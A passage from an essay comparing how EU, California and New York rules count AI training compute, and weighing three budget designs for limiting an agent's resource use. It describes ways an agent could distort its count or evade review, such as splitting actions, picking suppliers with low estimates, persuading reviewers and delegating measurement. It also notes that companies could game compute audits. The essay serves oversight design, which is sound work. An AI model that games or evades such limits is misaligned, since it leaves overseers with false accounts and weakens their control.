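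The general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 training examples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The guidelines then list exceptions. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a higher threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and a shorter definition. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. (Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning is training by reward.)

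| Computation | EU guidelines | California |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating artificial training data | Counts, unless the data are public | Not named |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Counts | Not named |
| Training a larger model from which this one learns | Doesn't count | Not named |
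| Training a reward model, which scores outputs during training | Doesn't count | Not named |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Doesn't count | Not named |

The exception for larger models concerns *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger parent model. Suppose a developer trains a parent with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, runs it for another $2 \times 10^{24}$ to generate private training text, and trains a small model on that text with $5 \times 10^{24}$. The small model's count is $7 \times 10^{24}$, which is below the EU threshold, although the whole process took $9.7 \times 10^{25}$. As the guidelines are worded, the developer could lower the count to $5 \times 10^{24}$ by publishing the text.

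If a developer distils ten small models from one parent model, including the parent in each small model's total would count the same training ten times, which is a good reason to leave it out. But if the developer built the parent only to make one small model, leaving it out undercounts the resources used to make that model.

Another exception covers computation that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. That wording may soon be outdated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. If an agent runs the experiments and applies the lessons itself, it isn't clear whether the exception still covers the computation.

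The EU guidelines also treat delegation and modification differently. If firm A has firm B develop a model and then puts it on the market, A is responsible for the model. An independent firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. Suppose the original training took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and three unrelated firms modify the model one after another, each using $9 \times 10^{24}$. Together they add $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly as much as the original training, but each firm stays below the one-third threshold of $10^{25}$.

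The definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* classify a developer by how much computing power it has used, or intends to use, on a model. A firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model would therefore probably not count as a frontier developer. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, is more than $500 million, so a company can't get below the threshold by splitting into subsidiaries.

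New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so the clause is evidence that a legislature can write such a rule, but it may not reflect what New York now requires. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with a law on frontier AI.

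These thresholds all exclude the computation used to run a finished model. A million agents could run on a model for a year without adding to the model's total, as long as nobody trained it on their output.

### Estimates from inside and outside

Developers estimate their own training computation. The EU guidelines offer two methods. One multiplies the number of chips $N$, the running time $L$, the chips' peak speed $H$ and the average share of that speed in use $U$:

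$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U.$$

The other works for some common language models and needs only the number of parameters $P$ (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D.$$

Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The guidelines accept an error of 30%, so a developer who reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations might have used $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, just over the threshold.

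Outsiders usually don't know what chips or data were used to train a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Those models fall below California's threshold regardless of capability, but a company with even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer.

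*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, shows how one such estimate went wrong. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models started with a training run of $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the work of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After Anthropic's disclosure he lowered the guess to about 25,000 chips, partly because he assumed the company had used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Chips of that generation typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The EU guidelines count every operation equally, so the counts for two training runs that use the same chips for the same time can differ by a factor of two.

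A fixed threshold also allows more as methods improve. Nesov thinks that new training techniques in 2026 helped about as much as tripling the computation would have. If that is right, $10^{26}$ operations can now produce a model that would recently have needed $3 \times 10^{26}$. A participant in the same thread saw this as bad news for treaties that would monitor only large computing clusters, but Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. If the work agents do per kilowatt-hour doubled every year, a cap of 20 kWh would permit 32 times as much work after five years. A cap on an agent should therefore have a review date, just as California's technology department has to review the state's definitions every year.

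OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This would avoid counting operations. But Jared Kaplan points out that the measure doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, so a developer could keep the loss constant and put all further effort into that stage.

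### Three designs for an agent

An operator could apply these lessons to an agent in at least three ways:

| Design | What it bounds | What it costs to run | How an agent could distort the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed budget:** exact metering and a short list of permitted purchases | Metered use, and the kind and quantity of purchases | Writing the list, and going without useful purchases that aren't on it | Getting as much as possible out of each permitted purchase |
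| **Purchase charge:** an estimate of supply-chain consumption for everything the agent buys | Upstream consumption, if the charges are high enough | Collecting data, and turning down good suppliers that have none | Seeking out purchases whose charge is too low |
| **Reviewed forecast:** people see a consequential estimate before they approve a large action | Nothing exactly, though large unexpected effects become less likely | Reviewers' time and delays | Splitting actions, choosing a favourable baseline, persuading the reviewers |

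With a closed budget, the operator might give the booklet agent 20 kWh of metered electricity and permission to order up to 100 booklets from any of three printers. If $b$ is the metered budget, $q_j$ the largest permitted quantity of item $j$, and $u_j$ the most that one unit of it could take, then total consumption is at most

$$b + \sum_j q_j u_j.$$

If no booklet takes more than 4 kWh along its whole supply chain, the bound is $20 + 100 \times 4 = 420$ kWh, and nobody has to measure the energy the printing actually uses. But the list entry must describe the booklet, because an agent permitted to order "100 booklets" could otherwise order 100 books of 800 pages each. An outside AI service should be on the list only if its use also counts toward the metered budget, since the agent could otherwise send it unlimited work.

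A purchase charge gives the agent more freedom. Suppose the operator charges twice the industry average when it knows only the price of the printing. An order from a printer without data would then add 520 kWh to the agent's account, while an order from one with a meter reading of 150 kWh would add 210 kWh. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) similarly would rather restrict some harmless AI research than leave out work that speeds up AI progress. But doubling the average wouldn't cover every printer. If 100 printers varied as much as Lenzen's rule implies, twice the average would be only a little more than one standard deviation above the average.

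The agent's freedom to choose creates a further bias, even if the charges are right on average. Suppose ten printers each need 260 kWh for the order, but the estimates vary around that figure in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 kWh. An agent that picks the lowest estimate will, on average, record only about 168 kWh. With a hundred printers, it will record about 110 kWh. The shortfall grows with the number of suppliers the agent compares, even though it hasn't lied or tampered with anything. The operator could reduce this bias by charging one figure for the whole category, or by checking the chosen printer's meter afterwards and correcting the account.

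A reviewed forecast can deal with effects that neither a purchase list nor a supply-chain figure includes, such as the fuel used when a campaign persuades thousands of people to drive somewhere. But if an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs ten minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours of work a day. Reviewing only the largest 1% takes an hour and forty minutes, but gives the agent a reason to divide large actions into small ones.

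Random checks can help with splitting. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing, publish a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor verify it. The record of each research job would identify the agent that started the job and any jobs or agents the job started, so an auditor could reconstruct the tree of delegation. The companies would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects they had classified as not advancing AI capabilities, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used.

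For an agent, a reviewer could sample actions in the same way. If a campaign accounts for 10% of the agent's consumption, 30 independent draws will include at least one part of it with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%.$$

Splitting the campaign into a thousand pieces doesn't change this, because the pieces still make up 10% of the total. But for a campaign that accounts for 1%, the probability is only 26%. The weights also have to come from metered or estimated consumption, so the sample would rarely include an action whose recorded consumption was far too low.

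Dean and Larsen expect companies to game even a system like theirs, for example by using outside computers or misclassifying research, and think this could happen without deliberate deception. They argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% under strong pressure, but that figure comes from their own analysis, not a trial.

The designs can work together. The agent could buy anything on the list, pay the charge for other purchases, and wait for a person's approval if it expected an action to cause more than 1,000 kWh of consumption.

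### Who pays for the measuring

All three designs use resources to measure resources, which again raises the LessWrong objection about an infinite series of limits, each covering the resources used to check the one before.

A fixed allowance for measurement ends the series. Suppose the booklet agent may use 1 of its 20 kWh for measuring and the other 19 for work. If its meter can be wrong by 5%, it stops work when the meter reads 18 kWh. Its true use is then at most 18.9 kWh, so it keeps to the limit without knowing its exact consumption, but up to 1.9 kWh of its working budget may go unused.

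An agent that wanted to use those last kilowatt-hours might look for a better meter. But if measuring and working share one budget, more precision soon stops being worthwhile. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* illustrates this with a slot machine. For a fee $c$, a player gets a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1, and can cash in only the best ticket. If the best so far is $t$, another ticket raises it on average by

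$$\int_t^1 (x - t)\,dx = \frac{(1-t)^2}{2}.$$

The player should therefore stop as soon as $t \ge 1 - \sqrt{2c}$. At a fee of 0.02, the player stops at the first ticket worth 0.8 or more, even though the player is trying to get as much as possible. Likewise, reducing the meter's error from 5% to 4% would free less than 0.2 kWh for work, so the agent shouldn't use 0.3 kWh to do it.

This reply fails if the agent can get somebody else to do the measuring. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* acknowledges that it is hard to write a penalty that holds an agent responsible for its delegates' thinking but not for all future human thinking. It also points out that a small, constant chance of escaping the penalty adds up. A 1% chance at each step becomes a 63% chance of escaping at least once in 100 steps.

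It is safer for someone other than the agent to measure what it consumes. The operator can use its ledger to refuse any request that would exceed the budget, so the agent doesn't need to measure anything. The energy the ledger uses counts toward the operator's account, as a fairly predictable overhead on each request. It should also be included in any shared total, because otherwise nobody's limit would cover it.

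An agent's operator may want the resource count to be low, so someone independent should check the measurement. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would monitor measurements such as how the company divides its computing among uses.

### If the limit counts everything

Including supply-chain consumption in a limit on all the consumption an agent causes would not rule out useful work. If the museum's staff think the booklets are worth the 271 kWh the order takes, they can set the cap at 300 kWh.

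The objection is much stronger for induced consumption. Suppose the booklets persuade 200 people to drive to the museum and each burns a litre of petrol, which contains about 9 kWh, adding 1,800 kWh in total. A cap of 2,100 kWh would allow this, but if 300 people came, the agent would exceed its cap. An agent trying to stay under the cap would therefore have a reason to make the booklets dull. Induced consumption is better suited to review by a person, who can consider whether the visits are worth the petrol.

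Westover and Sheffield considered a similar all-inclusive rule that would count everything an AI company does as improving AI capabilities. This rule would be simple and very hard to evade, but they prefer a more complicated definition, partly because it leaves companies free to use the rest of their computing for safety research.

Proposals for *bounded AI* would limit what a system can do, so that fewer of its effects need to be counted. Yudkowsky argued in *Limited AGI* that an AI with a task of limited scope may need only limited material and mental powers. Later proposals describe a system that is capable enough to be very useful in one field but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. People should also be able to limit and interrupt its effects, both within that field and outside it. AlphaFold fits this description well, because it has been very useful to biologists but can only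 predict the shapes of proteins.

Limiting an agent's abilities is difficult because they don't come in separate parts. Yudkowsky points out that a general AI doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that engineers could set to different strengths. The same is true of the booklet agent, whose language model can lay out a page, write software and bargain with a printer. Its operator can take away its means of payment in a minute, but taking away its ability to persuade people would be much harder and would probably ruin the booklets.
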